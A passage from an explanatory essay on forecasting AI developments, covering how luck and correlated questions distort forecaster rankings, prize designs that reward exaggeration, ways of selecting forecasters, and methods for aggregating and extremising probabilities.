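MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, also arrives at 400 questions for events with a 50% chance. A forecaster who is 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, but only about a 2% chance over 400. MacKay also gives a rule that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. If two people's forecasts typically differ by *δ*, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over *n* questions is at most *δ*/√*n*. For forecasts that differ by 10 percentage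 points over 100 questions, a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won a 64-match World Cup contest by 0.002 and concludes that the win was probably luck.

Luck affects a crowd's score as well. Metaculus simulated 64 yes/no questions on AI, assuming that the Community Prediction's probabilities were exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the Brier score was still worse than the 0.207 that the Community Prediction had actually received.

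### Few questions, and correlated ones

All these figures assume independent questions, which AI questions are not. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits AI well. Suppose each year is either fast, with every milestone having a 75% chance, or slow, with every milestone having a 25% chance, and nobody can tell in advance which. The best possible forecast is 50% on every milestone, which scores 0.25. Someone who always says 75% averages about 0.19 in a fast year, and someone who always says 25% does equally well in a slow year. With enough questions, the best forecaster will almost certainly lose to one of these two every year, and adding questions about the same year only makes this more certain.

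In the earlier illustration, 20 AI questions with a correlation of 0.3 gave about as much information as three independent ones. At that rate, Ann would need about 85 annual contests to collect the equivalent of 256 independent questions. The correlation was a guess, and many forecasters differ by more than 10 points, so the number of contests needed may be much lower. But AI Digest's survey had ten usable outcomes in 2025, and a ranking based on one such year is very weak evidence of which leading entrant is best.

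Operators can at least avoid counting the same information several times by giving related questions less weight. Metaculus gives each question in a group of *N* related ones a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Three related questions get 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, and 64 get about six in total. When Metaculus first applied weights to a contest for bots in 2024, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, and another fell from 18th to 36th despite having answered over 100 questions. The weights are partly a matter of judgment, but leaving them out assumes that all questions are independent.

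### Why the leader falls back

Suppose 100 equally skilled people answer 20 questions, and luck independently varies each person's score on each question with a standard deviation of 0.08. Their average scores will then have a standard deviation of about 0.018. The best of the 100 will typically finish about 0.045 ahead of the average, which looks like a large advantage, but their expected advantage in the next contest is zero. Scores regress towards the mean in this way because the people at the top of a ranking got there partly by luck, which does not carry over.

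When forecasters differ in skill, the winner of a contest keeps part of their lead in later ones, but may not be among the most accurate. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 people, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate people never won. The best forecasters made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score. Many others were typically about 10 points off, and a few of them outscored the best because their errors happened to point towards the actual outcomes.

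This result depends on assuming that some people are almost perfect and that everyone's errors are independent. When Aldous gave even the best contestants errors of 15 points, accurate people won more often, though less often than one might expect. Aldous also notes that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who had answered hundreds of questions, stayed accurate for two years after their selection, so their records can't have been mostly luck.

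A better estimate of someone's skill comes from shrinking their score towards the average. If luck has variance *σ*² per question and true skill varies between people with variance *τ*², the best estimate of a person's true advantage is

observed advantage × *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²).

If the standard deviation is 0.08 for luck on a single question and 0.01 for skill, *σ*²/*τ*² is 64. A forecaster who is 0.03 ahead after 20 questions should expect to keep 24% of that lead, or about 0.007. With the same lead after 256 questions, they should expect to keep 80%.

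Shrinking also makes records of different lengths comparable. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average peer score, those at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. Requiring at least 30 questions did not help much, because the people at the top had then answered barely more than 30. Metaculus then added imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone had at least 40. The current rule divides the total score by the time-weighted number of questions answered, or by 30 if that is larger. A forecaster who averages +60 on five questions gets 300/30 = +10 and ranks below someone who averages +20 on sixty. This rule is a simplified version of shrinking, but it stops reducing scores at 30 questions, which is too early. By the formula above, a person with 31 questions should still keep only about a third of their lead.

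### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. MacKay explains that a reward preserves this incentive only if it is proportional to the score, so a prize for first place gives forecasters a different goal from maximizing their expected score.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a competition that an accurate forecaster can't win. Alice correctly gives an event a 50% chance, while Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice would do best to say 0% or 100%, which would give her an even chance of winning.

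In contests where people submit forecasts in rounds, their incentives depend on their position. MacKay expects those in second or third place to gamble towards the end, reporting 100% for an outcome they believe is 55% likely. The leader wants to avoid risk. When MacKay was leading the first contest at York with a few matches left, he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead.

MacKay proposes collecting all forecasts in advance, which removes the endgame but not the original incentive to misreport. Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest collected forecasts beforehand, but the winner, Andrew Landgraf, still modeled what competitors were likely to submit and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no contest with a single prize and no element of chance can always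 make honesty strictly the best strategy.

The gain from exaggerating is largest in short contests. *Alignment Problems* simulated a perfect forecaster in a contest with five numeric questions and 30 opponents. Honest forecasts gave a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, and distorting two of the five raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting any one question gained much less. But ten strongly correlated AI questions may be equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

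Selection can encourage forecasters to exaggerate, because being selected is a prize. In the Good Judgment Project, the top 2% became superforecasters and got a paid trip to a conference. A platform that promises paid work to its top 20 gives everyone near the cutoff a reason to take risks, and some of those it selects will be people whose risky forecasts happened to be right.

Witkowski and colleagues mention a theoretical model in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, presumably because plain averages tend to be too moderate. But an operator can correct for that moderation when combining honest forecasts, whereas exaggeration of unknown size is hard to correct for.

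### Payments that keep forecasters honest

The simplest solution is to pay every forecaster in proportion to their score under a proper scoring rule. Few organisers do this because it requires many small payments and a single large prize attracts more attention.

Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and people with a negative total get nothing. Almost everyone who does well gets something, so there is less reason to gamble on first place. Squaring still rewards some risk, because a guaranteed total of 100 counts as 10,000, while an even chance of 50 or 150 counts as 12,500 on average. Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper if a tournament has enough independent questions, but a short AI contest is unlikely to have enough.

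Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by lottery. With *n* entrants and one question, a person's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Suppose one entrant believes 80% and knows that the only other entrant will say 90%. If the best score wins, an honest forecast wins only when the event fails to happen, a 20% chance, and a forecast just above 90% wins 80% of the time. Under the lottery, honesty gives a 50.5% chance and a forecast of 95% gives 49.4%.

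However, the prize depends mostly on chance. Even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance of winning. Holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries identifies the best forecaster given enough questions, but the number needed grows slightly faster than the number of entrants.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues propose making each person's chance of winning proportional to e^(*η* × total score), where the organiser chooses a small number *η*. With *η* = 0.1, each additional point multiplies the chance by about 1.1. Any sensible strategy stays close to honesty, though exact honesty is not optimal. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, but it rises sharply when questions are correlated. If each question can depend strongly on up to *b* others, the guarantee requires *b*²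 times as many questions, so blocks of five need 25 times as many.

An operator who wants a better combined forecast can give forecasters gradually more weight as their scores improve, rather than picking a winner. Without a cutoff, forecasters have much less reason to gamble.

### How to test one aggregate against another

An operator who claims that a selected crowd beats the whole crowd has to select people on one set of questions and test them on another. If the operator picks the ten people with the best scores over 20 questions from the 100 equally skilled people above, those ten will be about 0.03 Brier points better than the average person on the same questions by luck alone.

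The selection questions should also have resolved before the test forecasts were made. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus used 198 scored questions to choose a team of ten bots, then compared the team with ten Pro Forecasters on 99 others. Using separate questions kept the bots' luck during selection from counting in the test. But both sets ran during the same months, so an operator making live forecasts could not have selected the team this way. AI questions carry a further risk that one year of fast progress determines the results on both sets. People who expected fast progress would then be selected on the first set and do well on the second, and the test would seem to confirm their skill.

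The two aggregates should be compared on the same questions. In 2024, one of Metaculus's bots was 40th in the ranking of bots and first in the comparison with the Pro Forecasters. One reason was a question about a music award. The bot gave the event a 1% probability and lost 383 points when it happened. The Pro Forecasters had not answered that question, so it did not count in the comparison with them. Metaculus attributes such differences mostly to noise. For these comparisons, it uses a head-to-head score, which is 100 × ln(*p*/*q*) if the event happens, where *p* and *q* are the two forecasts.

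The forecasts should also date from the same moment, and neither group should be able to see the other's.

Finally, the operator should report the uncertainty in score differences. In spring 2026, the bot team scored 1.25 points per question below the Pro Forecasters, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to +2.37. The interval includes zero, so the Pro Forecasters' lead could have been luck. Its width implies that the score difference had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much variation, a difference of 1.25 points would need more than 800 questions to reach two standard errors.

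Metaculus checks such intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random set of questions from the actual list, allowing repeats, and records how often each side has the better score. For AI questions, drawing whole groups of related questions is safer, because drawing them one by one treats them as independent.

The operator should choose the score, the weights and the size of the selected group before seeing the results. If someone tries 20 independent selection methods that are no better than the crowd, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test.

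Comparing two aggregates usually takes more questions than comparing two people, because aggregates tend to be close together. For events with a true chance of 80%, the formula gives 1,600 independent questions if the selected crowd forecasts exactly 80% and the whole crowd is off by 4 percentage points.

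## Choosing the forecasters

Few operators can collect the hundreds of resolved questions needed to rank forecasters reliably, so most choose people based on shorter records or on signs of skill that appear before any question resolves.

### What the platforms require

Good Judgment recruits new superforecasters each autumn from Good Judgment Open. It asks for forecasts on at least 100 questions, over any number of years, according to the terms Bayesian quotes in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. The company looks most closely at average accuracy per closed question, but also considers comment quality and collegiality. Recruits go through a three-month probation.

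Metaculus takes its Pro Forecasters from the top 2% of its users by score. They also need at least a year of forecasting experience and a history of explaining their forecasts in comments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. The three Pros whom Metaculus profiles on its website have all worked on AI questions.

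The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) chose most of its Pro Forecasters by their past performance on its own site. It also offers a few places to people who have ranked in the top 50 on a similar site or have relevant professional expertise (*Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*). Its predecessor, Foretell, had much less demanding requirements. It invited 50 people, mostly those who had participated extensively and scored highest on at least 10 questions (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*).

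With the amounts of luck and skill assumed in the earlier example of shrinking scores, a forecaster who leads after 10 questions should expect to keep 14% of that lead, compared with 61% after 100 questions. Foretell's ranking was probably more useful for deciding whom to leave out than for identifying the best forecasters.

### Past accuracy

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that operators with enough time and money start with thousands of forecasters, ask them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project did roughly this. At the end of each season, it ranked the people in each experimental group by Brier score and invited the top 2% to be superforecasters in the next. Anyone who skipped a question received the group's median score on it, so people could not improve their rank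 just by avoiding hard questions.

As Aldous notes, the superforecasters stayed accurate for two years after their selection, though their teammates may have helped. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, among the project's forecasters more generally, people's ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for another. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation.

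Forecasters selected for their top scores in one season would still be a good group in the next, but much less exceptional than their first season suggested. Suppose skill and luck both follow a bell curve. The top 2% then finish on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, their expected average in the next season is about one standard deviation above the mean, which is better than roughly 83% of forecasters. About one in eight would make the top 2% again.

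Other ways of measuring give higher correlations. Atanasov and Himmelstein split each person's questions at random into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. Both halves covered the same period, so the correlation doesn't account for changes over time in people's effort or in the world. Karvetski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between seasons, but they multiplied accuracy by the share of questions a person had answered. People who answer many questions in one season presumably tend to do so in the next, which would raise the correlation. For an operator who selects people now to forecast next year, 0.4 seems the safer assumption.

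Profits on a prediction market are weaker evidence of skill than Brier scores. In the project's markets, the correlations in profits between seasons were only 0.25 and 0.18. An applicant who has made a lot of play money on Manifold may therefore have shown less skill than one who ranks equally high by Brier score.

A forecaster's record also predicts less about their skill when it comes from another subject. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty was 0.39. For discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, it was 0.31. Nobody has established the corresponding correlations between forecasting geopolitics and forecasting AI, but they are unlikely to be much higher.

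One response is to rank forecasters differently for different questions. In *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting*, Nebbione, Doran and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to judge which of two forecasts would be closer to the outcome. Its inputs were the forecasters' past performance, their stated confidence and the question's topics. It picked the better forecast more than 80% of the time on average, but a programming error had let some test questions into the training data, so the true figure is probably lower.

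This selection method is hard to apply to AI questions. The top 2% of AI Digest's 421 participants would be eight people, chosen on ten usable outcomes that mostly depended on how fast AI progressed that year. If an operator waits for 100 AI questions to resolve, the milestones of interest may already have passed.

### Contribution to the crowd

An accurate forecaster adds little to a crowd that already says the same thing. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much worse the aggregate would be without each person. In terms of the Brier score, person *j*'s contribution is

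*C*ⱼ = average of (aggregate's score without *j* − aggregate's score with *j*),

taken over the questions that *j* answered. A positive contribution means that the person improved the aggregate.

Suppose Dana, Emil and Faye forecast two events, a new chip export rule and a model release, and both happen.

| | Export rule | Model release | Own Brier score | Group's score without them | Contribution |
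|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40% | 90% | 0.185 | 0.163 | +0.002 |
| Emil | 30% | 90% | 0.250 | 0.141 | −0.019 |
| Faye | 80% | 40% | 0.200 | 0.216 | +0.056 |

Averaging all three forecasters' predictions gives a score of 0.161. Dana is the most accurate, but Emil makes nearly the same forecasts, so the group hardly needs her. Leaving Faye out would hurt the group's accuracy most. She did badly on the model release, where the other two could make up for it, but well on the export rule, where they were both wrong.

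Budescu and Chen then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. They tested this on 1,233 volunteers who had forecast 104 current events on a public website. To limit the effect of luck, they calculated contributions only for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, about 220 of whom had positive contributions. When the results are converted to Brier scores, the plain average of the 420 people's forecasts scored 0.163 and the weighted average 0.117, which is 28% better. Weighting all positive contributors equally gave a 17% improvement, so most of the gain came from choosing whom to include.

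In that test, the weights for each event came from all the other events, including later ones. A fairer test used 90 new events in early 2012 and based the weights only on outcomes known by then. The weighted average beat the plain one on 71 of the 90. Budescu and Chen reported a 39% improvement, but applying their formula from the first test to their average scores gives about 26%. On the 16 economic questions, the weighted average did worse than the plain one.

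Budescu and Chen found that weighting forecasters by their past scores made the aggregate 39% worse than the plain average. This isn't strong evidence against using track records, because the scores didn't adjust for question difficulty and forecasters chose which questions to answer. Budescu and Chen did not test peer scores, which remove most of this problem.

Contributions are unstable when the record is short. In the example, Faye would get 97% of the weight on the basis of two questions. Contributions also depend on who else is in the group. Faye's contribution would fall from 0.056 to 0.009 if someone joined who made exactly the same forecasts. An operator who selects the top contributors from a large crowd should therefore recalculate their contributions within the smaller group.

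Contributions may not carry over between subjects either. Budescu and Chen also studied professional forecasters of European inflation and economic growth, and found that 27% made positive contributions on both subjects, 32% on neither, and 41% helped on one and hurt on the other. On growth, even the weighted average did worse than giving every outcome the same probability, and choosing among forecasters doesn't help much if none of them knows anything useful.

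### Agreement with other forecasters

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people by comparing their forecasts with other people's, so an operator can use them before any question resolves. The simplest is the proxy score, the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

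The second term is the same for everyone, so the ranking depends only on each forecaster's distance from *q*. Nobody knows *q*, but if the crowd's forecast is close to it, ranking people by their distance from that forecast will give nearly the same order.

Agreement with the crowd is evidence of skill only if the crowd is roughly right. Suppose the true chance is 80% and two people say 85% and 60%, so the first is the better forecaster. If the crowd says 75%, their proxy scores (squared distance from the crowd's forecast, lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.0225, which ranks the better forecaster first. If the crowd says 40%, the scores are 0.2025 and 0.04, and the worse forecaster gets a much better score.

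Other versions compare people in pairs and correct for chance agreement. Two people who each say Yes to 90% of questions will agree on 82% of them even if they answer independently, so one of these methods rewards only agreement above that level. This keeps people from getting a good score by giving the same answer to everything.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tried five such methods on 14 sets of forecasts. They ranked the forecasters by agreement, kept the top 10% or the top ten, whichever was more, and averaged their forecasts. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, the mean Brier score over the 14 sets was between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on the method, compared with 0.145 for the average of everyone's forecasts.

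That is a large gain for a procedure that needs no outcomes, but some of it may be possible without selecting anyone. On the four sets from the Good Judgment Project, selection cut the average score from 0.081 to between 0.041 and 0.044. Extremising, which combines everyone's forecasts and then moves the result further from 50%, also scored 0.041. Extremising did much worse on the sets where the majority was often wrong, and selection had a clearer advantage there.

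Selecting forecasters by agreement also failed on some question sets. On one set, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions, the selected forecasters scored between 0.261 and 0.268, worse than the plain average's 0.237. On another, the plain average was very slightly better.

The theory behind these methods assumes that questions are independent and that people's information is independent given the outcome. AI questions violate both assumptions, since one strong model can resolve many of them at once and most forecasters read the same announcements. Anyone who had foreseen how soon a model would reach 33% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro would have been far from the experts' consensus and received a poor agreement score.

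### Updating, intelligence and expertise

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many predictors of skill in the same 515 people, who forecast independently in the Good Judgment Project. When a predictor was based on a person's forecasts, they measured it on half of that person's questions and measured accuracy on the other half. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the predictor were more accurate.

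| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Agreement with the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Small updates | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Reasoning and numeracy tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from 50% | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.10 |
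| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

People who changed their forecasts often and in small steps tended to do well. This may be partly because the project averaged scores over time, which rewards keeping up with the news. These habits are a weaker predictor of success in a contest that counts only one forecast per question, such as the ACX contest. They are also easy to fake. If forecasters learn that frequent small changes help them get selected, some will move their forecasts by a point every few days.

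The psychological tests measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One of them, the cognitive reflection test, consists of mathematical questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Two free tests predicted accuracy as well as a set of four that included two commercial ones. The advantage of the tests is that an operator can give them before people have made any forecasts. But a correlation of 0.28 is modest. If an operator kept the half of entrants with the highest test scores, their average accuracy would be only about 0.2 standard deviations above that of all entrants.

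The tests would probably predict even less among people who already follow AI closely. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where differences in IQ would explain little of the variation in accuracy. Most of AI Digest's participants had experience in AI, so they may well be a fairly uniform group too.

A test of whether people's probabilities are consistent with one another looks more promising. In a study that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, scores on an 18-item version correlated with accuracy at 0.50, and scores on a nine-item version at 0.39. But the study measured accuracy on only 11 forecasting questions, so these figures are quite uncertain.

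Asking people how expert they are is useless by comparison, because their ratings were highly consistent from question to question but had no relation to accuracy. Formal credentials did little better. In one medical study, doctors who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its results slightly worse than outside observers, although the difference could have been chance. The distinction between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, also did not predict accuracy in the project, although Tetlock had found it useful among political experts and popular accounts still present being a fox as a mark of a good forecaster.

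Forecasters who answered more questions tended to be slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). Platforms that select only people who have participated extensively get forecasters who are more likely to keep forecasting, but may give up a little accuracy.

Several of these predictors overlap. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined them in a statistical model without any outcomes, agreement of first forecasts with the crowd had the most weight, followed by distance from 50%. So the best forecasters tended to be on the crowd's side of the question but more confident. Using both measures also offers some protection against copying, because people who repeat a cautious crowd forecast will agree with it without being more confident.

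### Scoring the written reasons

Many platforms ask forecasters to explain their forecasts, and language models can now score these explanations cheaply. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each of their 55,000 explanations from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning. The patterns include using past cases or statistics and oversimplifying. They then used known outcomes to fit a statistical model that combines the sixty scores into one. Scoring all the explanations cost about $400.

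The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, where much of the luck averages out. Older text-analysis methods, such as counting types of words, reached 0.06 and 0.39.

The scores were much better at identifying weak forecasters than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasters into nine equal groups by the quality of their explanations. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 on their standardized scale from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third highest to the highest. Signs of poor reasoning, such as relying on gut feeling or looking only for confirming evidence, seem more informative than signs of good reasoning.

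In the tournament, human readers were less reliable judges than the model. Forecasters' ratings of one another's explanations had a correlation of 0.07 with forecast accuracy. The raters strongly preferred long explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. In a later experiment with different questions and raters, people did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), but the model was still better at ranking forecasters.

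The questions in that experiment resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the outcomes could not have influenced its marks. The tournament ended in 2015, so its outcomes might have been in the training data and led GPT-4o to give better marks to explanations that turned out to be right. The correlation per forecaster on the later questions was still 0.46. The researchers had not retrained the statistical model, so an operator with no outcomes to train on could use it too.

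Karvetski and colleagues then tested whether these scores help to select a better crowd. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the top 20 or top 10 by various measures, and compared their mean and median with those of all 30. The clearest gains came from ranking people by their accuracy in the previous season or by the average quality of their explanations. Ranking each forecast by the quality of its own explanation helped little, especially for the median.

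Suppose five people forecast 10%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and the person who said 10% gives a terrible explanation. Dropping that forecast raises the mean from 56% to 67.5%, but the median only from 65% to 67.5%. Screening corrects the median less because one extreme forecast distorts it less than it distorts the mean.

The test also gave explanations some advantage, because a forecaster's average covered the whole season, including explanations written after the question at hand, which a live operator would not have had. The forecasters of 2011 to 2015 wrote their own explanations, but a forecaster today can ask a language model for a balanced paragraph with base rates and counterarguments. If explanations decide who gets paid work, many people will probably do this, and the scores will then predict accuracy less well.

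### A new AI challenge with no resolved questions

For an open tournament with long-term questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein expect agreement with the crowd to be the most useful signal, followed by behaviour such as updating forecasts. They rate psychological and knowledge tests as moderately useful and past accuracy as less useful, because accuracy scores arrive too late. These ratings are their judgment rather than a test result, and they note that there is little evidence outside geopolitics and economics.

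On AI questions, the main danger of selecting forecasters by agreement is that it removes the people who could correct a shared bias. An operator can reduce this danger by using agreement to drop the weakest forecasters instead of picking a small elite. Suppose 300 people enter a challenge with 30 questions. The operator hides the aggregate and asks everyone for a first forecast and a short explanation on at least 15 questions, the minimum that Wang and colleagues required. The operator then drops only those who are in the bottom quarter for both agreement and explanations. If the two measures were unrelated, this would remove about 19 people. Someone who expects much faster progress than everyone else and explains why would stay.

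The operator should also judge forecasters' agreement with the crowd across different kinds of questions. Someone who is far from the crowd on benchmarks, chip exports and public opinion has probably misread the questions or answered carelessly. But someone who differs only on benchmarks may have an unusual view of AI progress, and the operator should keep that view until there are outcomes to test it.

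The operator can supplement agreement scores with forecasters' records from other platforms from the first day, if it shrinks those records heavily toward the average to account for their length and the change of subject. The operator should also include some questions that resolve within weeks, such as next month's leader on a public ranking. After a few dozen outcomes on reasonably independent questions, it can begin to judge forecasters by accuracy instead of agreement, starting with those who had the lowest agreement scores.

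## Combining the forecasts into one

Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90% that an AI system will reach a certain benchmark score by the end of the year. Common methods of combining these forecasts give results from 70% to 86%. The best method depends mostly on why the forecasters disagree.

### Mean, median and odds

The mean, which is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, is 74% here. The median, which is the middle forecast, is 70%. A single extreme forecast hardly affects the median. This protects against careless or malicious entries, but it also means that a well-informed outlier has little influence.

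A third average uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The geometric mean of odds for *n* forecasts is

*O* = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × … × *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)]^(1/*n*),

and the combined probability is *O*/(1 + *O*). The five odds are 1.5, 2.33, 2.33, 4 and 9. They multiply to 294, whose fifth root is 3.12, so the aggregate is 75.7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

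The choice among these averages usually makes little difference. In an informal check on 856 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event chances of 10% and 1%. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The mean is the right choice if one expert is correct, the other is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Suppose one person gives an AI milestone a 0.1% chance because she thinks the resolution criteria exclude companies' own test results, and another gives it 60% because he thinks those results count. If each reading is equally likely to be right, the combined forecast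 should be about 30%, which is the mean. The geometric mean of odds is 3.7%, which is too low because the 0.1% reflects her reading of the criteria, not overwhelming evidence about AI.

If both forecasters have read the rules correctly and have real evidence, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense, because it reflects how much stronger the evidence must be to justify 0.1% than 60%.

### Weighting recent forecasts and good records

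The operator can weight all three averages to give some forecasters more influence. If the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, the weighted mean is Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, and the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean of odds is Σ*w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)). To find the weighted median, the operator sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and takes the forecast at which the total reaches 1/2.

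Recency weighting gives more influence to newer forecasts, since someone who last looked at a question before a major model release has missed important evidence. To calculate its Community Prediction, Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*, and takes the weighted median. With five forecasters, the oldest forecast gets 9% of the weight and the newest 32%. The weighted median of the five forecasts in the example is 80% if they arrived in rising order and 70% if they arrived in falling order.

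With 100 forecasters, the newest ten have about 43% of the weight. Metaculus chose the formula so that when *N* people have already forecast, roughly √*N* people have to update to move the forecast substantially. A modest group reacting to news can therefore move it far, though a single newcomer can't.

This formula discounts old forecasts even if nothing has happened since. *Kairosis* (2024) proposes estimating when the crowd's opinion last changed and favouring the forecasts made since. A statistical test assigns a probability to each possible time of the last change, and each forecast's weight is the probability that opinion has not changed since it was made. Suppose the forecasts arrived in rising order, and the test finds a 70% chance that opinion shifted just before the fourth forecast and a 30% chance that it never shifted. The first three forecasts then get a weight of 0.3 each and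 the last two a weight of 1 each, for a weighted median of 80%. *Kairosis* reports better accuracy than standard methods on geopolitical questions. The method should suit AI questions, where news tends to arrive in bursts, but a question with 14 forecasters may give the test too little data.

Performance weighting uses the same formulas. If the forecasters who said 80% and 90% have the best records and get triple weight, the weighted geometric mean of odds gives 80.7%.

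### What a bolder forecast gains and costs

Extremising moves an aggregate *p* further from 50%. The usual formula is

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

which is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and one below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds of 3.12 become 5.50, and the forecast rises from 75.7% to 84.6%.

| Method | Aggregate | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
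|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Mean | 74% | 0.068 | 0.548 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 75.7% | 0.059 | 0.573 |
| Same, best two with triple weight | 80.7% | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| Same, all five equally, extremised | 84.6% | 0.024 | 0.716 |
| Same, best two only | 85.7% | 0.020 | 0.735 |

Extremising improves the score by 0.035 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.143 if it doesn't. It improves the average score only if events like this one happen more than 80.2% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

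Extremising everyone's forecast gives almost the same result here as keeping only the best two people. So an operator who compares a selected crowd with a plain average may credit selection with a gain that extremising would also have produced. This may explain part of the gain Wang and colleagues found from selecting forecasters by agreement.

### Why extremising can help

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) explains the main reason with an example. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster's odds go from 1 to 2, and each forecasts 2/3.

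If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the combined forecast should be 4/5, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce. The operator sees the same two forecasts in both cases, so it has to know or assume how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

In this example, the right exponent is 2 if the flips are different and 1 if the flip is shared. More generally, if *n* people start from even odds and have entirely separate evidence, the right exponent is *n*. For the five AI forecasts, that would give odds of 294 and a forecast of 99.7%, which is too high because the five people have surely read many of the same announcements. Using an exponent of 1.5 means assuming that most of their evidence overlaps.

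Random errors near the ends of the scale also pull the mean towards the middle. A person who ought to say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but can easily be 20 points too low. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that even if every forecaster is well calibrated, a weighted average of their differing forecasts is never the best possible forecast, whether they predict a probability or a quantity such as revenue. The weighted average needs to move away from the average outcome one would expect without any specific information.

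Estimates from real tournaments suggest fairly mild exponents. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports exponents of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite teams, based on three seasons of Good Judgment Project data. Elite forecasters may have needed a smaller exponent because they had already shared more of their information or were already more confident.

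### When extremising does harm

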